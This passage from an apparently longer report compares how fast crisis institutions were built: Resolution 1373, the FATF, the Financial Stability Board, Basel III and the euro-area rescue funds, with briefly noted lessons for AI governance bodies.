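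All these duties are binding because they follow the words "Decides that all States shall" or "Decides also that all States shall". In another paragraph, the Council only "calls upon" states to exchange intelligence, check asylum seekers for links to terrorism and join the existing treaties. It also used "calls upon" when it asked every state to report within 90 days on the steps taken, but later treated reporting as an obligation.

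A new body, the Counter-Terrorism Committee, would read the reports. It consisted of the Council's fifteen members, advised by independent experts. According to a United Nations record of a debate in January 2002, its first chairman, the British ambassador Jeremy Greenstock, said the committee would write to each government in confidence, ask for missing information and suggest changes to its laws. He said it would not judge states, define terrorism or publish lists of terrorist organisations.

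Greenstock also said that the resolution drew on language that all UN members had already negotiated in twelve conventions against terrorism. The rule on financing, for example, closely follows the 1999 treaty. The Council saved more time by leaving terrorism undefined. Governments had been arguing in the General Assembly about whether people who fight a foreign occupation can be terrorists, and Syria, Iran and Israel continued the argument at the January debate. The comprehensive convention meant to settle the question was still unfinished more than two decades later.

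None of the Security Council's five permanent members had much reason to veto the resolution in September 2001. It also suited Russia and China because they were fighting armed separatists whom they called terrorists.

### Reports from 191 states

The reports were due on 27 December 2001. By 10 January, 117 of the 189 members had sent one, according to International Information Programs, an office of the US State Department, and Greenstock called this an extremely good start. By October 2002, 174 had reported and the Council was still waiting for 17 (United Nations, 2002). Seven states, including Chad, Liberia and Tonga, had not written to the committee at all, according to UN News' *UN Counter-Terrorism Committee key tool in fighting menace, Chairman says*.

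In April 2003, only São Tomé and Príncipe, Swaziland and Vanuatu had never submitted a counter-terrorism report (UN News, *Security Council calls on UN Member States to submit counter-terrorism reports*, 2003). By 30 June, 21 months after the resolution, all 191 UN members, two more than in 2001, had submitted one.

The committee expected governments to answer its questions in further reports, and these were harder to get. According to a United Nations record of the Council's meeting in July 2003, the committee had received 154 second reports and 35 third ones, and 36 states were late. By the end of September, 48 were late. Angola's ambassador said that all the late states were developing countries and that they lacked the capacity rather than the will. The British delegate said that the work was becoming more technical while memories of the attacks were fading. Secretary-General Kofi Annan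 had said in January 2002 that governments' reports took up more than a quarter of the United Nations' resources for documents and that this could not continue for long.

A report is weak evidence of compliance, because a government can describe a new law it never enforces. The number of states that joined all twelve conventions on terrorism is a somewhat better measure. It rose from two in September 2001 (Botswana and the United Kingdom) to 24 a year later and more than 40 by June 2003. The Council did not give the committee a permanent expert staff until March 2004.

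### The financing convention

The General Assembly adopted the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism on 9 December 1999. States that join must criminalise the funding of terrorist attacks, find and freeze the money, and either prosecute or extradite suspects. The convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force.

*International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, shows that 43 states signed the convention in the 20 months between its opening in January 2000 and the attacks, but only Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan ratified it. The convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force. Antigua and Barbuda provided the last of these on 11 March 2002, six months after the attacks, and the convention took effect on 10 April. UN News'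 *UN treaty to curb financing for terrorism comes into force* counts 132 signatories and 26 ratifications by then, and 22 of the ratifications came after 11 September. At the earlier pace of four ratifications in 20 months, the convention would not have reached 22 until 2009.

The convention and the resolution imposed many of the same duties, so the two methods can be compared fairly directly. The resolution bound 189 states seventeen days after the attacks, while the convention bound 22 after seven months. The United States ratified the convention in June 2002, Germany in 2004, China in 2006 and Iran in October 2025, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* now lists 191 parties. The comparison slightly overstates how well the treaty did on its own, because the resolution urged states to ratify it.

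The slower method produced a more careful text. The convention defines terrorist attacks as the offences in nine earlier treaties and any other act meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government. It also lets states opt out of some clauses, as Algeria did with the clause on settling disputes.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) cannot bind states, but governments have often feared it more than the Counter-Terrorism Committee, which could bind them but did little to those that did not comply. The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created the FATF without a treaty at their Paris summit in July 1989 to keep drug traffickers' profits out of the banks. Its sixteen founding members were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries with relevant experience,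 such as Switzerland and Luxembourg.

Three working groups studied laundering methods, legal questions and cooperation between authorities (FATF 1990). The task force issued forty recommendations in April 1990, nine months after the summit. It began checking its own members against them in 1991, according to its anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019).

The G7 had expected the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to finish its work in 1990. Members kept extending its mandate until April 2019, when ministers made it open-ended, still without a treaty. *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) describes the members as having agreed to work together "in the form of a task force", and they decide by consensus.

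In early October 2001 the G7 finance ministers welcomed the task force's plan for an emergency meeting on terrorist financing (statement held by the G7 Information Centre). The task force, which by then had 29 governments and two organisations as members, met in Washington on 29 and 30 October and adopted eight special recommendations (International Information Programs, *FATF Cracks Down on Terrorist Financing*, 2001). The first was that countries should ratify the 1999 convention and carry out Resolution 1373. Others covered matters the resolution had left vague, such as licensing informal money-transfer businesses and recording the sender's name and account number on wire transfers.

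| Stage | Resolution 1373 and its committee | Days since the attacks | FATF rules on terrorist financing | Days since the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 28 September 2001 | 17 | 6 October 2001 | 25 |
| Founding text | 28 September 2001 | 17 | 30 October 2001 | 49 |
| Legal start | 28 September 2001 | 17 | 30 October 2001, by adoption (not binding) | 49 |
| First operation | 27 December 2001, first reports due | 107 | 1 February 2002, first self-assessment complete | 143 |

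Members had to assess themselves against the new rules by the end of 2001 and comply by June 2002. According to the OECD's *FATF Acts Against Terrorist Financing, Money Laundering and Non-cooperative Jurisdictions* (2002), they finished the first phase by 1 February 2002. Self-assessment is the mildest of the task force's checks. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other members examine a country's laws and how well they work, and the task force publishes the result. A country with serious failings can end up on a public list.

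The list makes the rules effective. Banks abroad treat customers from a listed country as risky, so they ask more questions, charge more or stop doing business there. The country's own banks and companies then press their government to change the law. Jimmy Gurulé, a US Treasury official, told reporters that fear of public exposure had already made several countries act quickly on money laundering, according to International Information Programs (2001). He had an interest in saying so, but the political scientist Julia Morse later found much the same pattern with the lists published since 2010.

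The task force published its first list in June 2000, eleven years after its founding. By the time of the Washington meeting, the list had 20 countries and territories on it, according to Agence Europe's *fatf/money laundering* (2001). The 49 days are therefore the time it took to add eight rules to a system that already had forty rules, inspectors and a penalty.

Hasty drafting caused problems here too. The eighth recommendation called charities and other non-profit organisations "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. Campaigners complained that some governments used this as an excuse to harass their critics, and the task force dropped the phrase in 2016. Countries outside the task force also had to follow rules they had not helped to write, although regional bodies modelled on the task force now give most of them a part in the evaluations.

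Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies on models for AI governance, groups the task force with the IAEA and the Financial Stability Board as bodies that set common standards and help countries apply them. The task force could therefore be a model for AI safety rules, but it is a poor model for a joint project because it has never had to build anything or hold much money.

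### Law made by fifteen states

Lawyers still argue about whether the Council was entitled to pass Resolution 1373. Critics say the Council was meant to deal with particular threats, and that general rules were left to treaties, which bind only the states that consent. In September 2001 the Council's fifteen members set criminal law requirements for all 189 UN member states. Most of these states had not ratified the financing convention, but the resolution bound them to many of its duties.

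Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, wrote in 2002 that the Council had started to legislate, since its new rules had no time limit and did not concern any specific dispute. He thought this power could be valuable if the Council used it prudently, because treaties were too slow for some problems. Stefan Talmon, an international lawyer, also defended the power in 2005, but argued that the Council could make general rules only to protect peace and security, and that those rules had to be proportionate to the threat.

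Defenders also point to the Charter, which lets the Council decide what counts as a threat to peace and does not require the threat to come from a particular country. States accepted this when they joined the UN. They then treated the resolution as lawful, and all 191 reported under it. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a government that objected in the autumn of 2001 risked seeming to side with al-Qaeda.

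The Council's second such law is a better test of what governments thought. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Council to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The request became more pressing in early 2004, when the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted to running a network that had sold nuclear technology abroad. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, again unanimously and under Chapter VII. It required states to forbid terrorists and other private groups to make, acquire or transport nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials at home and at their borders.

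The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 seven months after Bush proposed it, whereas it had adopted Resolution 1373 17 days after the 2001 attacks. There had been no new attack on that scale, and governments had time to object. At a public debate in April 2004, India complained that the Council was taking on wider powers to legislate for all states. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, argued that fifteen states could not speak for the rest, especially when five of them had nuclear weapons. As concessions, the sponsors wrote that nothing in the resolution would alter states' obligations under existing weapons treaties, and limited its monitoring committee to two years, a term the Council has since extended several times. Pakistan voted in favour.

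States had six months to report, and they complied more slowly than in 2001. After the deadline, the committee's Romanian chairman said that 67 member states had not reported, according to UN News' *More than 100 reports due to UN anti-terror panels not yet submitted*.

### Listed without a hearing

Resolution 1373 left each government to decide whose money to freeze, because it created no UN list of terrorists. The Council already had a list under Resolution 1267 of October 1999, which first targeted the Taliban and later al-Qaeda. A separate committee of the Council's fifteen members ran that list and added any name a government proposed unless a member objected. The committee did not have to hear the person or show them the evidence. Removing a name also required every member's agreement, so a single government could keep someone on the list.

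The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. He denied any link to terrorism and sued. A lower EU court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out a UN Security Council decision. The European Court of Justice overturned that ruling in September 2008. It held that EU measures must respect basic rights even when they carry out UN decisions, and that Kadi had been given neither a hearing nor an effective way to challenge the freeze. The judgment left him on the UN list, so EU governments' duty to carry out UN sanctions now conflicted with their duty to follow EU law. The European Commission put him back on the EU list within three months. He sued again and won, with a final judgment in July 2013.

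The Council responded in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests to be taken off the list. At first the Ombudsperson could only report to the committee. Since 2011 the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee votes to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012 after such a review, eleven years after listing him. The Ombudsperson deals only with the list that covers al-Qaeda and, more recently, Islamic State. People whose funds a government has frozen under Resolution 1373 must rely on that country's courts.

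## The Financial Stability Board, 1999 to 2013

Like the Financial Action Task Force, the Financial Stability Board grew out of a G7 initiative and has no treaty. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories to look for dangers to the world's financial system and agree on what to do about them. Governments announced it on 2 April 2009, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, but most of the Board already existed under another name.

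### The Financial Stability Forum

Thailand ran out of reserves to defend its currency and let it fall on 2 July 1997. Panic spread to Indonesia and South Korea, and in August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debts. A month later the Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded a group of large banks to rescue Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that had borrowed so much that its collapse might have damaged its lenders.

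On 3 October 1998 the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors asked Hans Tietmeyer, the president of Germany's central bank, to recommend any new structures the financial system needed. On 30 October, before he reported, they agreed to bring the main international institutions and national authorities together. Tietmeyer's *International Cooperation and Coordination in the Area of Financial Market Supervision* (1999), dated 11 February, explained that banking, insurance and securities supervisors each had their own international committee, the IMF watched whole economies, and nobody had enough information to judge the risks to the system as a whole.

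He proposed a forum to replace the temporary groups that the G7 kept convening, and wrote that "sweeping institutional changes are not needed." Each G7 country would send one person each from its finance ministry, central bank and main financial supervisor. Delegates from international bodies would bring the membership to 35, few enough for a real discussion. A small secretariat would work at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel that serves central banks.

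The G7 endorsed the plan at a meeting in Bonn nine days later. (The Board's charters date this to 20 February, but the Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Establishes Working Groups* (1999) page gives 22 February.) The Forum first met in Washington on 14 April 1999, just over six months after the ministers had approached Tietmeyer. It set up working groups on hedge funds, offshore financial centres and short-term capital flows, according to Tietmeyer's *Evolving Cooperation and Coordination in Financial Market Surveillance* (1999).

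Keeping the Forum small meant leaving out the countries where the crisis had begun. Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Singapore joined in September 1999, but Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea did not. The Forum collected existing international financial standards and chose twelve for all countries to adopt. Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016) describes this as a legitimacy problem, because the countries expected to change their practices had no say in the choice.

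### From Lehman Brothers to the Pittsburgh summit

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Banks stopped lending to one another, and governments spent the following weeks rescuing them. The bankruptcy is the latest event that could plausibly count as the trigger. Markets for mortgage debt had seized up in August 2007, and the Forum had sent the G7 a full set of recommendations on the crisis in April 2008, according to the Financial Stability Board's archive.

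The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Brazil, first met on 15 November, in Washington. Their *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) blamed the crisis partly on regulators in some advanced countries, who did not "adequately appreciate" the risks building up. Spotting such risks had been the Forum's job for nine years, but rather than abolish it, the leaders declared that it "must expand urgently" to include emerging economies. They set a deadline of 31 March 2009 for the most pressing reforms and agreed to meet again by 30 April.

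The Forum decided in March to admit the rest of the G20, Spain and the European Commission, which doubled the number of member countries and territories from 12 to 24. The G20 leaders met in London on 2 April. The G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009) turned the enlarged Forum into the Financial Stability Board. A progress report on the 47 actions the leaders had promised in Washington accompanied the declaration.

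The Board's members took on new duties to apply international financial standards, including the Forum's twelve, and to let other members review how well they did so (Financial Stability Board, 2009). The Board also gained tasks, such as drawing up plans for the failure of a bank that operates in many countries. At its inaugural meeting in Basel on 26 and 27 June, it set up three committees, one of them to prepare the reviews (Financial Stability Board, 2009).

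The leaders endorsed a charter for the Board at their Pittsburgh summit on 25 September 2009, and it took effect that day. The Board had been working without a charter since April (Financial Stability Board, 2009). On the same day, it also issued standards on bankers' pay, meant to stop bonuses from rewarding reckless lending. No parliament had to vote on the charter or the standards.

| Stage | Forum | Months since Thailand's devaluation (2 July 1997) | Board | Months since Lehman's failure (15 September 2008) |
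|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 30 October 1998 | 16 | 2 April 2009 | 7 |
| Founding text | 20 February 1999, Tietmeyer's plan endorsed | 20 | 25 September 2009 | 12 |
| Legal start | None | – | 28 January 2013 | 52 |
| First operation | 14 April 1999, first meeting | 21 | 25 September 2009, pay standards | 12 |

Which operation counts as the Board's first is debatable. The Forum had published principles on pay in April, so the September standards partly continued its work. The Board's first peer review, also on pay, came out in March 2010. Counting to that date gives a lead time of 18 months.

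### A new body or an old one

Official accounts differ on the Board's age. The Deutsche Bundesbank's *Financial Stability Board (FSB)* page dates it to February 1999, when ministers set it up under the name of the Forum. The Banque de France calls it "a new player". The G20 (2009) leaders' statement in London also promised a "new" board, but as a successor to the Forum.

The Bundesbank has the better case on how the Board works. Mario Draghi, the governor of the Bank of Italy, chaired the Forum and then the Board, and the secretariat stayed at the BIS. The Forum had admitted the new members itself, three weeks before the London summit, and much of the Board's first agenda consisted of Forum papers. The argument that the Board was a new body rests on politics. China, India and Brazil now had seats, the Board reported to the G20 as well as to its own members, and each member had agreed to let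 the others inspect its record. Indonesia and South Korea also finally gained seats, although Thailand still has none.

The creation of the forum in 1998 and 1999 is therefore a more useful guide than its expansion in 2008 and 2009 for anyone who has to start without one. The forum first met about six months after the G7's request and 21 months after the Thai devaluation. Even then, it borrowed offices and staff from the BIS and relied on committees of supervisors that had existed for years. The seven months of 2008 and 2009 are better evidence of how quickly governments can enlarge an informal body and widen its tasks in a crisis.

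### An association under Swiss law

The Board operated for more than three years without being a legal entity. It could not sign a contract in its own name, and it depended on the BIS for money. In November 2011 the G20 asked for a more permanent arrangement. The Financial Stability Board's *Report to the G20 Los Cabos Summit on Strengthening FSB Capacity* (2012) concluded that a treaty organisation was not appropriate "at this juncture". It recommended an association under Swiss law, which can be founded with little more than written articles and a decision by the members.

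The members took that decision in Zürich on 28 January 2013. The BIS continued to host the Board and agreed to keep providing its funding and services (Financial Stability Board, 2013). Members pay no fee because the report had advised against one for the time being.

Becoming an association gave the Board legal personality but no authority over its members. Its policy work still runs under its charter. Article 16 of the 2009 charter reads "This Charter is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations" (Financial Stability Board, 2009), and the 2012 charter kept that sentence word for word (Financial Stability Board, 2012). By the definition of legal start used for the other institutions, the Board's start date is 2013, but the legal change that year made little practical difference to banks or governments.

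### What the Board can and cannot do

The Board can write standards on subjects no other body covers, and it reviews the work of the committees that write the rest. It monitors whether members carry out their commitments and publishes the results. It also lists the banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. The first list, in November 2011, had 29 banks. The Board updates the list each year using a method designed by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank supervisors that also has its secretariat at the BIS. Banks on the list are expected to hold extra capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and to have plans for closing down without public help.

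Only national authorities can make a bank do any of this. The Board decides by consensus, has a staff of a few dozen, and cannot fine banks or lend to them. When Credit Suisse, a bank on the list, collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take it over instead of using the wind-up plan that Swiss authorities had prepared under the Board's standards.

The G20 missed one of its main deadlines before the Board became an association. It had promised to reform the market in derivatives traded privately between banks by the end of 2012. At the Zürich meeting, four weeks after the deadline, members were still urging one another to change their laws. They also heard that "significant work" remained on rules for closing failing banks. The Board could record both delays and ask for faster progress, but it could not pass the laws itself.

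Microsoft also sees the Board as a model for managing new global risks from AI. Governments could probably set up a similar committee within a year if they had an existing network to expand. But the Board, like the Financial Action Task Force, is a poor guide to a joint frontier AI project.

### Basel III

After the quick early steps, the Basel Committee took until December 2010 to publish the full text of its new rules on bank capital, known as Basel III. In June 2009 it had promised a proposal by the end of the year, and it published one that December. Central bank governors and heads of supervision agreed on the main figures on 12 September 2010, almost two years after Lehman failed.

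The old rules required a bank's common equity, the safest kind of capital, to equal at least 2 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments with riskier ones counted more heavily. Basel III raised the minimum to 4.5 per cent and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent, making 7 per cent in all. The European Union and the United States wrote most of this into law in 2013, and it began to apply to their largest banks in January 2014.

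Three years from text to law was reasonably quick, and banks did not wait for the final deadlines. The average common equity ratio of large international banks, measured by the new rules, rose from about 7 per cent in 2011 to nearly 13 per cent in 2019, though investors and national supervisors were demanding more capital regardless of the rules. Governments did not always copy the rules faithfully. The EU kept its version even after the Basel Committee judged it "materially non-compliant" in December 2014.

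The slowest part concerned how banks measure risk. Large banks could use their own models, and different banks' models gave very different answers for similar loans. The committee took until 7 December 2017, more than nine years after Lehman, to agree on limits to these models. The most disputed limit was the output floor, which stops a bank's models from bringing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the standard method's figure. For example, if the standard method gives 100 billion dollars and the bank's models give 60 billion, the floor raises the bank's risk-weighted assets from 60 billion to 72.5 billion. At 7 per cent, the common equity it needs rises from 4.2 billion to almost 5.1 billion.

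The committee postponed the start of the 2017 package from January 2022 to January 2023 because of the pandemic. None of the three main Western jurisdictions met either date. The EU came closest, and has applied most of the package since 1 January 2025. Its output floor does not take full effect until 2030, with some concessions after that, and the European Commission has twice postponed the part on trading losses, most recently to 1 January 2027.

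American regulators published a draft in July 2023 that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16 per cent overall. Banks campaigned against it, including on television. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michael Barr, outlined a version with an increase of about 9 per cent, but the regulators never issued it. After the change of administration in 2025 they decided to write a new draft, planned for early 2026. The United States entered 2026 without a final rule, eight years after its officials agreed to the package. Since a new rule needs public consultation, the approval of several agencies and time for banks to prepare, it is unlikely to apply before 2027.

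The American delay held up the others. European officials justified their postponements by saying that EU banks might lose trading business to American competitors with lighter rules. In January 2025 the Bank of England moved its start date from 2026 to 1 January 2027 to see first what the United States would do. Most governments had likewise waited for Congress before ratifying the trade organisation's charter in the late 1940s. The last British rules, on the models that banks use to measure trading risks, are due to take effect in January 2028, more than nineteen years after Lehman failed.

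## The euro area's rescue funds since 2010

In the spring of 2010, several of the sixteen countries that then used the euro looked likely to need loans, and Europe had no institution that could make them on the scale required. Over a weekend, finance ministers agreed to create one, and they set it up as a company four weeks later. Its permanent successor, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), needed a treaty, which took effect only in September 2012.

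### Shut out of the bond markets

Governments usually repay old bonds by selling new ones, so they depend on investors to keep buying. In October 2009 a new Greek government disclosed that the country's deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported, and investors began to doubt several other euro countries too. They sold those countries' bonds, prices fell, and the interest on new borrowing rose to levels that national budgets could not sustain, according to *Defending a symbol*, a chapter of the European Stability Mechanism's own history. A country replacing 50 billion euros of old bonds pays 2 billion a year in interest at 4 per cent, but 4 billion at 8 per cent. The higher interest makes default more likely, so investors demand still higher rates and may eventually refuse to lend at all. A country with its own currency can devalue or ask its central bank to buy its bonds, but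 euro countries had given up both options.

EU law seemed to bar the other governments from helping. Article 125 of the EU treaty, the no-bailout clause, forbids a member state to take on another's commitments. It was meant to discourage governments from borrowing too much in the hope that their neighbours would pay. On 2 May 2010 the euro countries agreed anyway to coordinate loans from each government to Greece, but this calmed investors for only a few days. By the end of the week banks had almost stopped lending to one another, and Ireland and Portugal looked close to losing access to the markets as well.

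### The weekend of 7 to 10 May 2010

The leaders of the euro countries met in Brussels on Friday 7 May. Around midnight they agreed that the European Commission, the EU's executive, would propose a rescue fund and that finance ministers would consider it on Sunday. They wanted a decision before Asian markets opened on Monday morning, but had not settled the fund's size or who would control it. The ESM's *The €750 billion weekend* gives a detailed account of the next two days, based on the recollections of people involved.

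Benjamin Angel, a Commission official, wrote the proposal between two and six on Saturday morning, after his superior called him in on Friday night. The proposal had two parts. In the first, the Commission would borrow up to about 60 billion euros with the EU budget as security and lend the money on. It already ran a similar fund for EU countries outside the euro, such as Latvia and Hungary. In the second, it would borrow far more, and the member states would guarantee the debt.

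The ministers accepted the first part, a small EU fund. Its legal basis was Article 122(2), which allows EU aid to a member state in difficulties caused by exceptional events beyond its control. It was debatable whether a debt crisis that followed years of heavy borrowing met that description. The regulation creating the fund is dated 11 May.

The second part failed on Sunday night. Germany preferred separate loans from each government, as for Greece, but other countries did not want to repeat such a complicated arrangement. Maarten Verwey, then a Dutch finance ministry official, asked the Germans what troubled them and concluded that they were willing to give guarantees, but not to the Commission, because this would shift power to it. After midnight he suggested a special purpose vehicle, a company set up for one limited task. The euro governments would own it, guarantee its bonds and close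 it to new business after three years. The German minister accepted.

Little analysis went into the amount. Thomas Wieser, a senior finance official, thought 200 billion euros would be enough but asked for 400 billion because he expected governments to halve the figure. Nobody objected, and the ministers then added 40 billion so that the company and the small EU fund would together have 500 billion. They counted on another 250 billion from the IMF, which never publicly confirmed a figure, and announced a total of 750 billion.

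It had taken them about two days, but they had only promised the money. The company did not yet exist, and most governments needed new laws before they could guarantee its debts. Meanwhile, the European Central Bank (ECB) bought the bonds of the weakest countries. Jean-Claude Trichet, its president, later pointed out that the bank could intervene immediately while governments still had to build their capacity. The calmer markets of that week are therefore weak evidence that a promised institution can stop a panic by itself.

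### A company under Luxembourg law

On 7 June 2010 a notary read out the founding deed of the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF, or the Facility) at Luxembourg's finance ministry. The official gazette printed the company's statutes the next day (Mémorial's *European Financial Stability Facility, Société Anonyme* (2010)). The Facility was a public limited company, the form that many banks and manufacturers use. Luxembourg was its only shareholder for the first few weeks and put up 31,000 euros of capital, according to ESM's *All eyes on Luxembourg*. The other governments bought shares as they completed their domestic procedures, so none of them could delay the founding.

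The company and the governments also concluded a contract that set out how it would lend. The text, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book's *EFSF Framework Agreement*, describes these steps:

1. A euro country asks for a loan, and the Commission negotiates economic conditions with it, in liaison with the ECB and the IMF.
2. The guaranteeing governments approve the loan unanimously.
3. The Facility sells bonds to investors and lends the proceeds to the country, after holding back a reserve.
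4. If the country fails to repay and the reserve is too small, investors can claim the rest from the guarantors.

Each government guaranteed 120 per cent of its share of a bond. A country with a 20 per cent share of a 5 billion euro bond guaranteed 24 per cent of the debt, or 1.2 billion euros, plus 24 per cent of the interest. The extra guarantee protected investors if some guarantors could not pay. No government had to pay more than its own stated limit. Germany and others would not accept bonds for which each government was liable in full.

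The contract took effect in two stages. The general rules needed confirmation from at least five states with two-thirds of the guarantees. The duty to issue guarantees needed confirmation from states with 90 per cent, not counting countries already receiving help, so Greece could not hold it up. Parliaments therefore had to be involved again, and Ireland's, for example, passed an act on 3 July. In June governments expected the Facility to be operational within the month, according to Agence Europe's *Eurozone's financial stability mechanism is in place*, and in July its chief executive, Klaus Regling, promised it would be ready by the end of that month. On 4 August Italy's confirmation took the total past 90 per cent, and the Facility could sell bonds from that day (EFSF (2010)). The last three governments finished joining in December, which did not affect its work.

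Regling began in June with a laptop and a telephone. The European Investment Bank, the EU's development lender, rented him part of a building and handled the accounts and computers. The German government's debt agency sold the bonds. He planned for a staff of twelve. On 20 September all three large credit rating agencies gave the Facility their top rating, which it needed to borrow cheaply.

### Ireland's loan

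Officials had hoped that the fund's existence would be enough and that nobody would use it. Ireland asked for help on 21 November 2010. A week later, EU ministers approved a package of up to 85 billion euros, including up to 17.7 billion from the Facility.

On 25 January 2011 the Facility sold its first bond, raising 5 billion euros for five years at 2.89 per cent. Investors offered 44.5 billion, and Japan's government bought a fifth of the issue. The Facility needed to raise more than the 3.3 billion Ireland had asked for because it kept cash in reserve to protect its rating (EFSF (2011)). Ireland received the money on 1 February, 72 days after its request and almost nine months after the weekend in Brussels.

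For much of that time, no country had asked the Facility for a loan. It was legally ready in August, and a country that asked then could probably have had money in the autumn, once the ratings were in place. Three to five months is therefore a better estimate than nine of how long the Facility took to build. The small EU fund reached Ireland first, with 5 billion euros due on 12 January, according to Mondo Visione (2011). That fund needed no company or national guarantees, and the Commission already knew how to sell bonds, but it could lend at most 60 billion euros.

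The Facility's design also had drawbacks. Some governments had hoped to keep their guarantees out of their own debt figures, but two days after the first bond sale the EU's statistical office decided that they had to be included. The reserves and the need for a top rating also meant that the Facility could lend much less than €440 billion, so governments agreed in 2011 to raise their guarantees to €780 billion. Each government again had to get approval at home. Slovakia's parliament rejected the increase on 11 October, which brought down the government, and approved it two days later. Although Luxembourg could found the Facility without consulting other countries' parliaments, the Facility needed their approval to borrow on a large scale.

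### A treaty signed twice

EU leaders endorsed a permanent fund in October 2010. It would hold its own capital rather than rely on guarantees, as the earlier rescue funds did. Opponents in Germany had challenged the earlier rescues in court, so Chancellor Angela Merkel's government wanted a firm legal basis for the new fund. In December the leaders agreed on a short addition to Article 136 of the EU treaty. It allows euro countries to set up a stability mechanism "if indispensable to safeguard the stability of the euro area", with strict conditions on any aid.

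The leaders decided that the euro countries would create the fund by a separate treaty among themselves, not as an EU institution, and that the EU treaty would only confirm that they were allowed to. Vítor Gaspar, then about to become Portugal's finance minister, later said that a new EU institution would have taken much longer, according to the ESM history. The slow approval of the short addition to the EU treaty supports his view. It needed approval by all 27 EU members, including ten that did not use the euro, and took effect only on 1 May 2013, after the Czech Republic ratified it. By then the Mechanism had existed for seven months.

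Angel again wrote the first draft, after two days in his office with the statutes of every international financial institution he could find. Governments cared most about money and votes. They agreed on 700 billion euros of capital, paying in 80 billion and committing to provide the other 620 billion on demand, so that the Mechanism could lend up to 500 billion. Angel thinks governments would have refused such a structure in May 2010 and came to believe a better one was possible because of the Facility. He may be biased, since he helped to design both, but the ministers' arguments that weekend support his view.

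Finance ministers signed the treaty on 11 July 2011 and then had to rewrite it. The first version could have required private investors to accept losses before a country received aid, and investors were already nervous about Greek debt. It also let any one government block a loan. The second version, signed on 2 February 2012, moved the reference to private investors into the preamble and allowed urgent decisions to pass with 85 per cent of the votes. It also brought the planned start forward from July 2013 to July 2012. Rewriting the treaty took almost seven months, nearly as long as ratifying it.

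Article 19, kept from the treaty's early drafts, lets the Mechanism's governors (the finance ministers) add new kinds of assistance without changing the treaty. The drafters knew that the next crisis might need tools that nobody had yet designed.

### Two court cases

The treaty would enter into force once states with 90 per cent of the capital had ratified it. Germany held 27 per cent, so it could block the treaty alone. France, Italy and Spain could each do the same. Estonia's supreme court was also considering a challenge, but Estonia held less than 1 per cent and could not have delayed the other countries.

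Both houses of the German parliament approved the treaty on 29 June 2012. Opponents immediately asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop the president from signing it into law. More than 37,000 citizens filed complaints, the most in the court's history, according to *Judicial Restraint and the Return to Openness*, an article on the judgment. They argued that the treaty could commit Germany to more than its agreed share and take control of the budget away from parliament.

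A full judgment could have taken years, but the Federal Constitutional Court held a hearing on 10 July and gave a provisional ruling, *2 BvR 1390/12* (2012), on 12 September. The court refused to stop ratification, but Germany first had to ensure, in a form that bound the other members, that its liability could not rise above its share without its consent. That share was about 190 billion euros, or 27 per cent of 700 billion. The other governments agreed to a joint declaration saying so. Germany deposited its ratification on 27 September, and the treaty entered into force that day, 90 days after the parliamentary vote.

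Thomas Pringle, an independent member of the Irish parliament, had brought the other case in April 2012. He argued that the Mechanism broke the no-bailout clause and that governments could not change the EU treaty so significantly through the simplified procedure they had used. The Irish courts referred his questions to the EU's Court of Justice. All 27 judges heard the case on 23 October and ruled against him on 27 November. They reasoned that a country borrowing from the Mechanism still owes its own debts, so the lenders do not take on its commitments. They also held that the addition to Article 136 gave the EU no new powers and that the euro countries could found the Mechanism before the addition took effect.

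The court reasoned that the addition confirmed a power governments already had. Without it, though, they might not have persuaded Germany. Governments had also taken a considerable risk by setting up the Mechanism before the judges ruled. By then it had existed for two months, and its first loan was about two weeks away.

### The company as a bridge

| Stage | Facility (company) | Months since 7 May 2010 | Mechanism (treaty) | Months since 7 May 2010 |
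|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 10 May 2010 | 0 | October 2010 | 5 to 6 |
| Founding text | 7 June 2010 | 1 | 2 February 2012 (first version 11 July 2011) | 21 |
| Legal start | 7 June 2010 | 1 | 27 September 2012 | 29 |
| First operation | 1 February 2011, loan to Ireland | 9 | December 2012, loan to Spain | 31 |

The Friday of the summit is the latest plausible trigger. Counting from Greece's disclosure in October 2009 adds about seven months to every figure.

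The Facility made its first loan 22 months before the Mechanism did, and during that time it lent to Ireland, Portugal and Greece. Spain asked for help for its banks on 25 June 2012. On 20 July, while the German case was still pending, ministers approved a programme that would begin under the Facility and move to the Mechanism. The Mechanism's first payment, in December, was about 39.5 billion euros for Spain's banks.

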